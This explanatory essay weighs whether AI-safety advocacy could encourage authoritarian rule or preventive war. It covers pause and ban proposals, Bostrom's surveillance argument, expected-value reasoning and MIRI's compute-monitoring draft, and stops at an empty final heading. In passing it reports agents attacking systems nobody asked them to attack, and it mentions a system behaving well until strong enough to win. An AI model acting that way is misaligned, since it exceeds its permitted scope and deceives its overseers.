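# Whether AI-safety advocacy risks encouraging authoritarian politics or a global war

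## What is the worry, and who holds it?

AI-safety advocacy is the public effort to make governments restrict or supervise the development of artificial intelligence because it might cause a catastrophe. Advocates worry most about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental work. New Humanist, a British magazine, traces the fear to two ideas. The first is that such a system's goals might differ from ours, which researchers call misalignment. The second is that more resources and fewer obstacles would help it achieve any goal, and humans could be both a resource and an obstacle. Estimates of the danger vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that the magazine cites, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence, once achieved, would wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it within a century. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey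 Hinton, according to Common Dreams, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks an asteroid strike is more likely.

Since 2023, warnings about the dangers of AI have spread from specialist circles into open letters, company essays and bills in the United States Congress. Critics answer that the alarm is itself dangerous because frightened democracies may use emergency powers and suspend freedoms, so that fear will, in New Humanist's phrase, "harden law into tyranny". They also warn that fear may drive states to race each other for the technology, or to bomb a rival's data centres before the rival gets ahead.

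### What advocates ask for

How much of this applies depends on what advocates request, which varies widely. Disclosure is among the mildest requests. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, at first mostly wanted transparency laws, and backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that transparency was no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his reason was that the model Claude Mythos Preview had disrupted cybersecurity around the world. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he now thought government should be able to block dangerous AI.

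On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog entry of 2 August, reports 1,324 signers, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. As Willison (2026) quotes the statement, they asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. This request leaves open whether to use the tools, which Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes as meant for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary".

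By September Amodei thought it was necessary to pace frontier AI development. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not want training to stop. At the end of November he said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wanted Congress to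 require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

Calls for an outright pause came earlier. In March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangerous ones to come. Others find his own proposal far too weak. Häggström (2026), who wants a halt rather than a slowdown, had earlier compared it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. In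 *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, after reading about the 14 days, he corrected the second figure to 85.

A ban on superintelligence goes further still, though it can leave weaker systems alone. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed "safely and controllably". The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, both prominent on the American right, and Susan Rice, who served in Democratic administrations.

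In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the demand into a bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names some employees of AI companies who support it.

According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Nobody could train or modify such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Superintelligence would be permanently illegal, and reckless violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds a "corporate death penalty" and export controls to hinder superintelligence abroad. It also defines superintelligence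 more loosely, as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, whereas The Standard's account uses "surpasses". A regulator could plausibly argue that the looser wording bans systems already on sale.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari then called for a pause and a ban on "day 1" of the new Congress, and Sanders asked the incoming majority for the same.

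Some campaigners think a national law cannot be enough. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour call for a prohibition on artificial superintelligence (ASI) that covers every country. They oppose an American-only ban on new data centres, which they call unilateral disarmament. Their agreement would take effect only once a critical mass of countries had joined. Members would monitor one another, answer violations with export controls, sanctions or embargoes, and recognise a "legitimate right to self-defense against countries that pursue ASI".

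### Three claims

The worry bundles together three claims, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

**The enforcement claim** is that governments could enforce the restrictions only by repression or force. The claim is weak for disclosure laws, which need only inspectors and fines, but much stronger for a worldwide ban, because somebody must find hidden training runs and stop them. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that training a model equivalent to GPT-2, an early language model, once cost about $43,000 and now costs about $73. They use the figures to show that a ban on new data centres would not achieve its aim. The figures also lend support to the enforcement claim, because a limit on large computers might have to extend to smaller ones as methods improve.

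**The pretext claim** is that governments will use alarm about AI to take powers nobody requested. Advocates cannot rebut it by showing that their own requests are modest, because it concerns what officials do with the fear. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a version of this claim in criticizing Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that Amodei had written at length about how to keep AI in check but had not explained what would restrain the regulators who control the kill switch.

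Scholars of international relations call the process behind this claim securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that measures outside normal politics become acceptable. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders spoke of terrorism in this way, and Congress widened the government's surveillance powers within weeks. The process is complete only if an audience accepts what it is told. On 2 December 2026, Sanders told the Senate that AI is a national emergency. As Gioino (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, only the president can formally declare one, and the speech changed no law. Sanders was also asking Congress to act, which is normal politics. According to the pretext claim, a president will one day use the same language and the powers that come with it.

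**The race claim** is that warnings about AI convince states that it is decisive, so they race for it or attack rivals. A state that hears how much harm AI could do also learns how it could use AI against an enemy. In his June essay, Amodei called AI models "tools of global and national strategic consequence". Anthropic's earlier statement *Paris AI Summit* held that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian countries cannot use it for "global military dominance". The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* connects Amodei's fear of more advanced Chinese AI with his view that his company must help the United States.

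However, it is hard to show that warnings about AI's dangers caused a race. President Trump dismisses the warnings but still writes "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a post that GZERO Media quotes. Salesmen and investors also tell governments that AI will decide the future, and those claims alone could lead a state to start racing.

An attack on a rival could be pre-emptive or preventive. A pre-emptive attack responds to one that the defender thinks is imminent. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, though historians dispute how close Egypt really was to attacking. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this description, although American officials described it as pre-emptive. Many lawyers think the law leaves some room for pre-emption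 but hardly any for prevention. The difference also matters in practice, because a state that fears some distant danger can always find a reason to strike now.

Bombing a data centre because its owner might build superintelligence in two years would be preventive. Leahy and Alfour speak of self-defence against countries that "pursue" superintelligence, which sounds closer to prevention than to pre-emption, but they don't specify whether they mean military force. An advocate could reply that nobody can defend against a finished superintelligence, so it would be too late to act once an attack was imminent. If governments accepted that argument, they could use it to justify a wide range of preventive action.

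### What would count as authoritarian

Government is authoritarian when officials hold powers without fixed limits, courts cannot check them, and citizens cannot remove the people in charge. Ordinary regulation does not count, even when it is strict, expensive or foolish. States license medicines, inspect reactors and imprison people who build nuclear weapons illegally. Sanders and Casar say they used the penalties for that last crime as their comparison.

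New Humanist offers a similar test for democratic laws on AI: legislators should debate them in public, and the laws should be open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. The European Union's AI Act does well on most of these points, but it lacks a sunset clause, a date on which the law lapses unless legislators renew it.

The American ban bill is much harsher, but it still has to pass both chambers, and prosecutors would need a conviction before anyone went to prison. Its weak point is that the pause ends only when the new department has its staff and rules, so an administration could prolong it by leaving posts empty. The department's secretary would also adjust the compute threshold every year. These are reasons to tighten the drafting, but they fall well short of rule without courts or elections.

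### Who holds the worry

Libertarians distrust any state that can decide who may run which computation, and many technology investors agree with them. Peter Thiel, who belongs to both groups, was among the first to warn that regulation driven by fear could do more harm than good. The nationalist right distrusts international bodies. In *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, written for The New American, Dragu (2026) raises the possibility that the warnings are "an excuse for global control". The nationalist right is split, as Bannon's signature on the 2025 statement shows.

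Critics on the left usually make a different complaint, that the people to fear are those who already own the technology. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of extinction lets executives avoid dealing with the harms their products already cause. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and says the risk comes from "the technofascists". These critics think a new law against runaway machines would leave the owners in place.

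Scholars of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future prospects, have their own reason to worry. By common definitions, a permanent tyranny is also an existential catastrophe, so measures to prevent one such catastrophe could cause another. Nick Bostrom has written about how much policing it might take to prevent catastrophe, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have criticised their field for the politics that such reasoning could support. Some safety advocates share the concern. Some who draft international agreements to halt AI development concede that enforcement would create opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they judge the present course even more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute lists the loss of freedoms and civil liberties among the dangers of the race to superintelligence.

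Many of these people have money at stake. Thiel has invested in Palantir and OpenAI, and Le Pogam's company sells AI products. The advocates have financial interests too. GZERO Media notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them a reason to describe their models as all-powerful, and that both face bottlenecks in building data centres, so a slower pace would suit them. A financial interest is a good reason to check an argument, but it does not refute one. To check Le Pogam's complaint about the officials with the kill switch, for example, one would ask whether a law that lets an agency extend the waiting period also limits how often it may do so, and who can overrule the agency.

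## Does a risk of extinction justify extreme measures?

Officials who took extreme measures against AI would have to give a reason, and the risk of human extinction seems to provide one in four steps:

1. The extinction of humanity would be worse than almost anything else that could happen.
2. Even a small reduction in its probability is therefore worth a great deal.
3. Governments can achieve some reductions only by extreme measures, such as monitoring everyone all the time or attacking a country that will not cooperate.
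4. Governments are therefore justified in taking those measures.

Most people accept the first step. How far they should accept the second depends on whose lives they count. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity never leaves Earth. If all of them count, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million saves 100 million lives in expectation (the lives at stake multiplied by the change in probability). If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same cut saves 80, which no reasonable government would consider enough to justify putting a camera in every home. The case for such a measure would be much stronger if it cut the risk by five percentage points, because that would save 400 million living people in expectation.

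Philosophers disagree about how to calculate the value of reducing extinction risk. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. On her view, tiny reductions in the risk lose most of their value, but large reductions are still valuable.

The fourth step does not follow from the first three alone. A measure can do enormous good and still be wrong because a milder one would do as well or because it violates rights that no benefit can override. It can also cause a disaster similar in size to the one it is meant to prevent. This last objection is the strongest, because a person can accept all the arithmetic and still raise it.

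### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known defence of the third step is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey rather than black because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

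His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade. The hypothesis therefore covers disasters well short of extinction, although he mentions a stricter version limited to existential catastrophes.

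The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to prevent virtually all illegal acts by individuals or small groups, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary. Many actors pursue money, power or status, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

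He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | Strong global governance |
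| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Very many actors each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up | Global governance, usually with ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who meant no harm set it off | More caution by whoever goes first, if nobody careless follows |

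Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is an example of policing that could handle Type 1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload encrypted video and sound. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and machines and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to around US$140 per person a year. He thinks the system would plausibly pay for itself through savings on ordinary crime.

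He also warns that a system like this would take many years to build, whereas the warning before a Type 1 disaster might be hours or days. A state could therefore build the system early and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch the rest on. To reduce the risk, he suggests designing the system so that it can't operate without permission from several independent parties.

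In an endnote, Bostrom gives the race to build superintelligence as an example of Type 2a, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a more reckless rival. For Type 2a, he writes, better domestic surveillance is about as likely to make matters worse as to help, since the problem lies between states. His analysis therefore implies that the panopticon is the wrong tool for an AI race among a few companies and governments. It would become relevant if small groups could build catastrophic systems on ordinary computers, which is why the falling cost of training matters.

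Even then, he favours only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, though people seldom mention this limit. Training an AI model is not yet an act of that kind.

Bostrom argues that worldwide surveillance and global governance would make it safe to keep inventing, so his case for surveillance is not a case for banning AI. He thinks halting all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he approves of giving up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as finding a cheaper way to enrich uranium. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence want to prevent one invention, and whether a ban would also require surveillance depends on how hard superintelligence is to build.

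### Did his critics misread him?

Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance, which an authoritarian state could take over. A defender can cite plenty of text against this reading. Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes how surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and how a captured world government could end political progress for good. He gives considerations for and against, but writes that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". The names he gives to the tag and the officers also hardly suggest that he is promoting such surveillance.

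Cremer and Kemp anticipated the defence. In a note, they point out that Bostrom published in a policy journal, included a list of policy implications, and presented the idea in a TED talk, on a popular podcast and in the magazine *Aeon*. They think this shows a willingness to consider, and even justify, measures that people would normally find unconscionable.

Bostrom thinks his hypothesis gives "a considerable reason in favor" of comprehensive surveillance and global governance, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for the protection they would bring. He does not go as far as recommending the panopticon. He chose to say little about the drawbacks because he thought people already knew them. That is acceptable in philosophy, but a minister who already wants surveillance can quote the arguments for it and ignore Bostrom's caveats.

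The economist Robin Hanson objected to Bostrom's focus on the benefits of stronger governance in a November 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, written while a draft of Bostrom's paper was circulating. Hanson admires Bostrom and thinks it fair to look for unappreciated benefits, but only if somebody also looks for unappreciated harms. He worries that "bad cases make bad law", a lawyers' warning against writing rules around extreme cases. An unlikely scenario that favours more government is very hard to weigh against an equally unlikely one that favours less.

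Hanson also questioned the claim, made by many people in the technology industry, that small groups could do more and more damage. He had yet to see a data series that showed it for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had compared weapons by lethality and cost and found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. This is good evidence against the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable, but weaker evidence against Bostrom, because a single unprecedented invention would be enough to prove him right.

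### Fear as a road to power

Cremer and Kemp's larger complaint is about the assumptions of the whole field, which they call a "techno-utopian approach". It has three parts: the transhumanist hope for beings with better lives than ours, the utilitarian aim of maximising total well-being, and the view that effects on the far future can outweigh effects on people now. Together, these imply an overwhelming duty to protect an immense future, if necessary by exceptional actions. Cremer and Kemp warn that such assumptions may be especially vulnerable to securitization. A speaker who can describe almost any obstacle as a threat to 10¹⁶ lives always has an excuse for going beyond normal politics, and almost any harm to living people will look small beside that number.

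One reply is that people can fear extinction without holding these views. Cremer and Kemp agree that people with very different values have reason to avoid extinction, and they want researchers to study it separately from theories of what humanity should aim for. Much of the criticism does not apply to a campaigner who talks only about the danger to people alive today.

Cremer and Kemp are also awkward to cite against AI-safety advocacy as a whole, because they would have welcomed some of what advocates now request. They criticise Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), an influential book on existential risk, for recommending research on safe advanced AI instead of "delaying, stopping or democratically controlling" AI. In their opinion, the techno-utopian approach made the field too reluctant to restrict the technology. They want citizens with many different values to deliberate about which risks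 to take, and those citizens could choose a moratorium.

They do show that the field has influence. A report by the UN Secretary-General mentions existential risk, and Boris Johnson referred to Ord when he was Britain's prime minister. But these references are very different from the use of emergency powers, and the charge of securitization is still a prediction about what officials might do.

Peter Thiel has made the same prediction in religious terms, in interviews and in a series of lectures in San Francisco in 2025. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who comes to rule the world before its end. Thiel thinks older stories never explained convincingly how the Antichrist would win power. He suggests that the Antichrist would do it by talking constantly about Armageddon. People frightened of nuclear war, climate change, engineered diseases and AI would accept a world state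 strong enough to prevent them all. That state would rule under the slogan "peace and safety", which Thiel takes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. He grants that the dangers are real, but complains that people who discuss existential risks leave out the risk of a totalitarian world state.

The complaint has some merit, but Thiel describes a route to world government without showing how likely anyone is to take it. Eighty years of fear about nuclear weapons have produced treaties and inspectors but no world government. Rival states have strong reasons to refuse one, and they can agree to limit a single technology without merging. Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, who interviewed Thiel in June 2025, suggested that an aspiring world ruler would want excellent surveillance tools and might find them at Palantir, the data-analysis company that Thiel co-founded. If technology can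 help a tyrant hold power, leaving it unrestricted is dangerous too. Fear of the Antichrist can also be exploited, for instance by a politician who calls every safety rule a step towards tyranny.

### Tyranny as an existential catastrophe

A secular version of Thiel's argument had been in print since 2008. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why totalitarian governments had not lasted. His answer was that Nazi Germany lost a war, while in the Soviet Union and China the successors of Stalin and Mao lacked their predecessors' zeal, and people could see that other countries were richer and freer. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, and new technology might help it to watch its subjects and choose loyal successors. Caplan put the chance of such a government arising within a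 thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand at 5 per cent. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it fell to one, though he admitted that all these numbers were guesses. He warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for world government.

Scholars of existential risk cannot easily dismiss this, since most of them already count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp report that Ord lists permanent dystopias alongside extinction and unrecoverable collapse.

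Suppose AI brings a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and strict controls would cut this to 5 per cent but create a chance of permanent tyranny. Let V be the value of a future in which humanity survives and stays free. If extinction and permanent tyranny would each destroy all of that value, both are worth zero.

| | Extinction | Permanent tyranny | Neither | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
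| No controls | 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.90V |
| Controls with a 3% risk of tyranny | 5% | 3% | 92% | 0.92V |
| Controls with a 6% risk of tyranny | 5% | 6% | 89% | 0.89V |

The controls are worth having in the second row and harmful in the third, whatever the size of V. It could stand for ten billion lives or for 10⁵⁸, the largest figure that Cremer and Kemp quote from Bostrom, and 0.89V would still be less than 0.90V. Whether to adopt the controls therefore depends on whether they reduce the risk of extinction by more than they increase the risk of tyranny, not on how vast the future might be.

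The result depends on treating the two disasters as equally bad. If life under permanent tyranny were worth half as much as life in freedom, the controls in the third row would come out ahead, at 0.92V. They would break even if it were worth one sixth as much. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If it were as bad as a free future is good, even the 3 per cent risk would be too high, because the second row would fall to 0.89V. Cremer and Kemp add that nobody can identify a dystopia without first deciding what is valuable, so people with different values will fill in the table differently.

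People who care only about those alive today have less reason to treat extinction and tyranny as equally bad. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, while tyranny would leave most of them alive and some fairly content. The counter-argument from tyranny is therefore most persuasive to people who care about the far future, whom critics also most often accuse of excusing extreme measures.

The zero in the top row favors the critics of controls, because even without controls a company, a general or a president might use AI to seize power permanently. Only the difference controls make to that risk should count against them. Bostrom makes the related point that a careful surveillance system, built by well-meaning people in calm times, might lower the risk of totalitarianism if it prevents a worse one that others would throw together in a crisis. That might happen, but governments could make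 the same argument for any surveillance system they wanted to build.

The size of the future matters again when the harm is temporary. If a government were certain to lift harsh controls after ten years, protecting a large enough future would outweigh the harm of almost any decade. So a defender of extreme measures has to show that they would end. The table has to include any chance that they would not, because permanent controls would mean losing the same future. This defeats arguments from very small probabilities. Someone who wants mass surveillance because it cuts the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million must also know that it adds less than that to the risk of permanent tyranny, and nobody can estimate political risks so precisely.

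### Letting accidents happen

Extreme measures could include deliberately letting an accident happen, not only using police or bombs. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes ways humanity might survive the arrival of very powerful AI. One is a lasting worldwide ban, and they think a serious accident could lead governments to agree on one. In their "Crucial Scenario", a safety technology prevents an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody stops AI development. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity.

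They argue that safety research therefore has a hidden downside, because an accident that it prevents might have led to a ban. They propose "accident leveraging", or working to ensure that an accident or near miss results in a ban. They do not conclude that people should stop preventing accidents. A particular accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, and preventing it spares the victims.

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred read this as a proposal to let accidents happen. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also think the warning might never arrive, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was strong enough to win. In a December 2025 reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that they support causing accidents or, in the morally relevant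 sense, allowing them.

The reply works for a campaigner who does nothing to cause an accident and has a draft treaty ready when one occurs. It works less well for a suggestion Cappelen and colleagues make in their original paper, that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for accidents over laws that require a licence before release. They note that the first kind of law prevents fewer accidents. A legislator who chose it in order to leverage accidents would be relying on people being harmed.

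An expected-value calculation seems to support the choice. Suppose the small city has 100,000 inhabitants. If we count only people now alive, its loss would be worth accepting for any increase of more than one in 80,000 in humanity's chance of survival. If we also count 10¹⁶ future people, the threshold falls to one in a hundred billion, and almost any theory of how accidents lead to bans would imply a larger increase than that. Most moral traditions forbid the choice in both cases, because it uses the deaths of some people as a means of persuading the rest.

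The arithmetic also leaves out the other effects of a city's destruction. Bostrom expects that in his easy-nukes scenario, after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Cappelen and colleagues mention that rulers might ban further AI development to entrench their authority. Sterri and Skjelbred, who would rather seek support for a ban from workers angry at losing their jobs to AI, admit that rapid unemployment could produce a fascist or authoritarian backlash. An advocate who counts on a catastrophe to bring about a careful ban therefore has to explain why frightened governments would stop at the ban. The advocate would also have to keep this reasoning secret because, as Sterri and Skjelbred observe, people who did nothing to prevent an accident will find it hard to campaign on it afterwards.

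## How much surveillance would limits on AI need?

The number of people governments would have to watch depends on what they limit. A rule that companies must report very large training runs applies to a few dozen firms at most, while a ban on discovering better training methods applies to anyone with a computer who could think of one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, has drafted an agreement that includes both kinds of rule and several in between. Its technical governance team published the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. A Coalition Technical Body would do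 the daily work under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the two countries. The team calls its numbers guesses and does not expect governments to sign soon, but the draft is specific enough to show who would have to admit inspectors and what the inspectors would see.

### Reporting large training runs

Some laws already make developers report large training runs. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission when the training of a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 makes developers who pass 10²⁶ operations publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Officials learn who is building a large model, roughly how large it is and how the company tests it, which is far less than bank supervisors know about banks.

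MIRI's draft has much lower thresholds and demands much more information.

| Operations used in training | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Monitoring would therefore begin at a thousandth of the European threshold. The ban would cover models like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese system that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they propose limiting computation and leaving a margin for error.

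Before a monitored run, the developer would have to give the Technical Body's staff access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Staff could ask for copies of the unfinished model and halt the training if its abilities worried them. Because training data can include medical records, bank details and trade secrets, staff would read it under supervision, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. Even so, American and Chinese companies would each have to open their code to officials from the other country. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires anything close to this.

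### Registering chips

Officials cannot check reports of training runs unless they know where the computers are. The draft therefore covers every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are data-centre chips made by the American company Nvidia. Within 120 days, each country would have to move these clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types, numbers and connections, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified that they had been destroyed. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do with rented ones.

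New chips are the easy part to monitor because officials could follow them from the factory by watching a few large companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them. The United States already restricts AI chip exports. Some critics call enforcing such controls a step towards a global surveillance state. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, dismisses that as nonsense because governments already have similar policies in many industries. He was writing about export controls, not MIRI's draft, but his point also holds for a register of large clusters, since states already record the serial numbers of cars and aircraft without becoming tyrannies.

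Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. To find such chips, officials would have to go through past sales records and question the people who build and maintain data centres.

### Inspecting data centres

A register shows where chips are but not how they are being used. MIRI's draft would let the Technical Body post inspectors in data centres, install tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips had been used for, and inspectors could rerun some of the work to check. Inspectors would mainly be trying to tell whether chips were training a model or running a finished one to answer requests, which is called inference. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables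 could allow inference while preventing training. If inspectors could not tell which was happening, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Governments already watch some industries this closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without federal inspectors present. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites around the world.

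However, inspectors who rerun a sample of a data centre's work might see private messages, medical scans and company accounts, whereas reactor inspectors don't learn how people use the electricity. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to learn only what they need, and engineers may eventually build chips whose work can be verified without revealing the data. Until then, customers would have to trust the inspectors. The draft allows gentler methods at sensitive sites such as military data centres, so military secrets might be better protected from foreign inspectors than patients' medical data.

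Governments could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. The Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Each government would therefore depend heavily on its own satellites and spies, and the draft commits both to using them.

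### Limits on small clusters

In their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, propose a stricter limit than the one in MIRI's draft. Nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Manufacturers sell eight H100s in a single server, which would have cost around $250,000 in 2025. Asterisk's review, *More Was Possible*, notes that frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips. Transformer's *Book Review* calls the book's remedies "draconian".

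The limit in MIRI's draft is 16 chips, which would have cost about $500,000. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, and the full text says the limit might have to fall to eight. At either level, officials would have to watch professors and small start-ups as well as large companies. The draft's plan for finding clusters within a country shows that they would also need different methods.

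| Chips (H100s) | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registration | Methods the drafters rate very useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews, satellites |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Compulsory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Compulsory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
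| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Compulsory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | 32 years | None | None |

A satellite can spot a large data centre by its power lines and waste heat, but not two servers in a basement. To find those, police would pose as buyers or sellers of chips and infiltrate smuggling networks. They already do this to catch arms and drug dealers, and courts in free countries permit it within limits. But AI chips have many more legitimate uses than heroin does, so more innocent people would come under suspicion.

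The draft would require governments to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when somebody was collecting enough chips to form a cluster, but not to register every chip.

### Limits on research and publication

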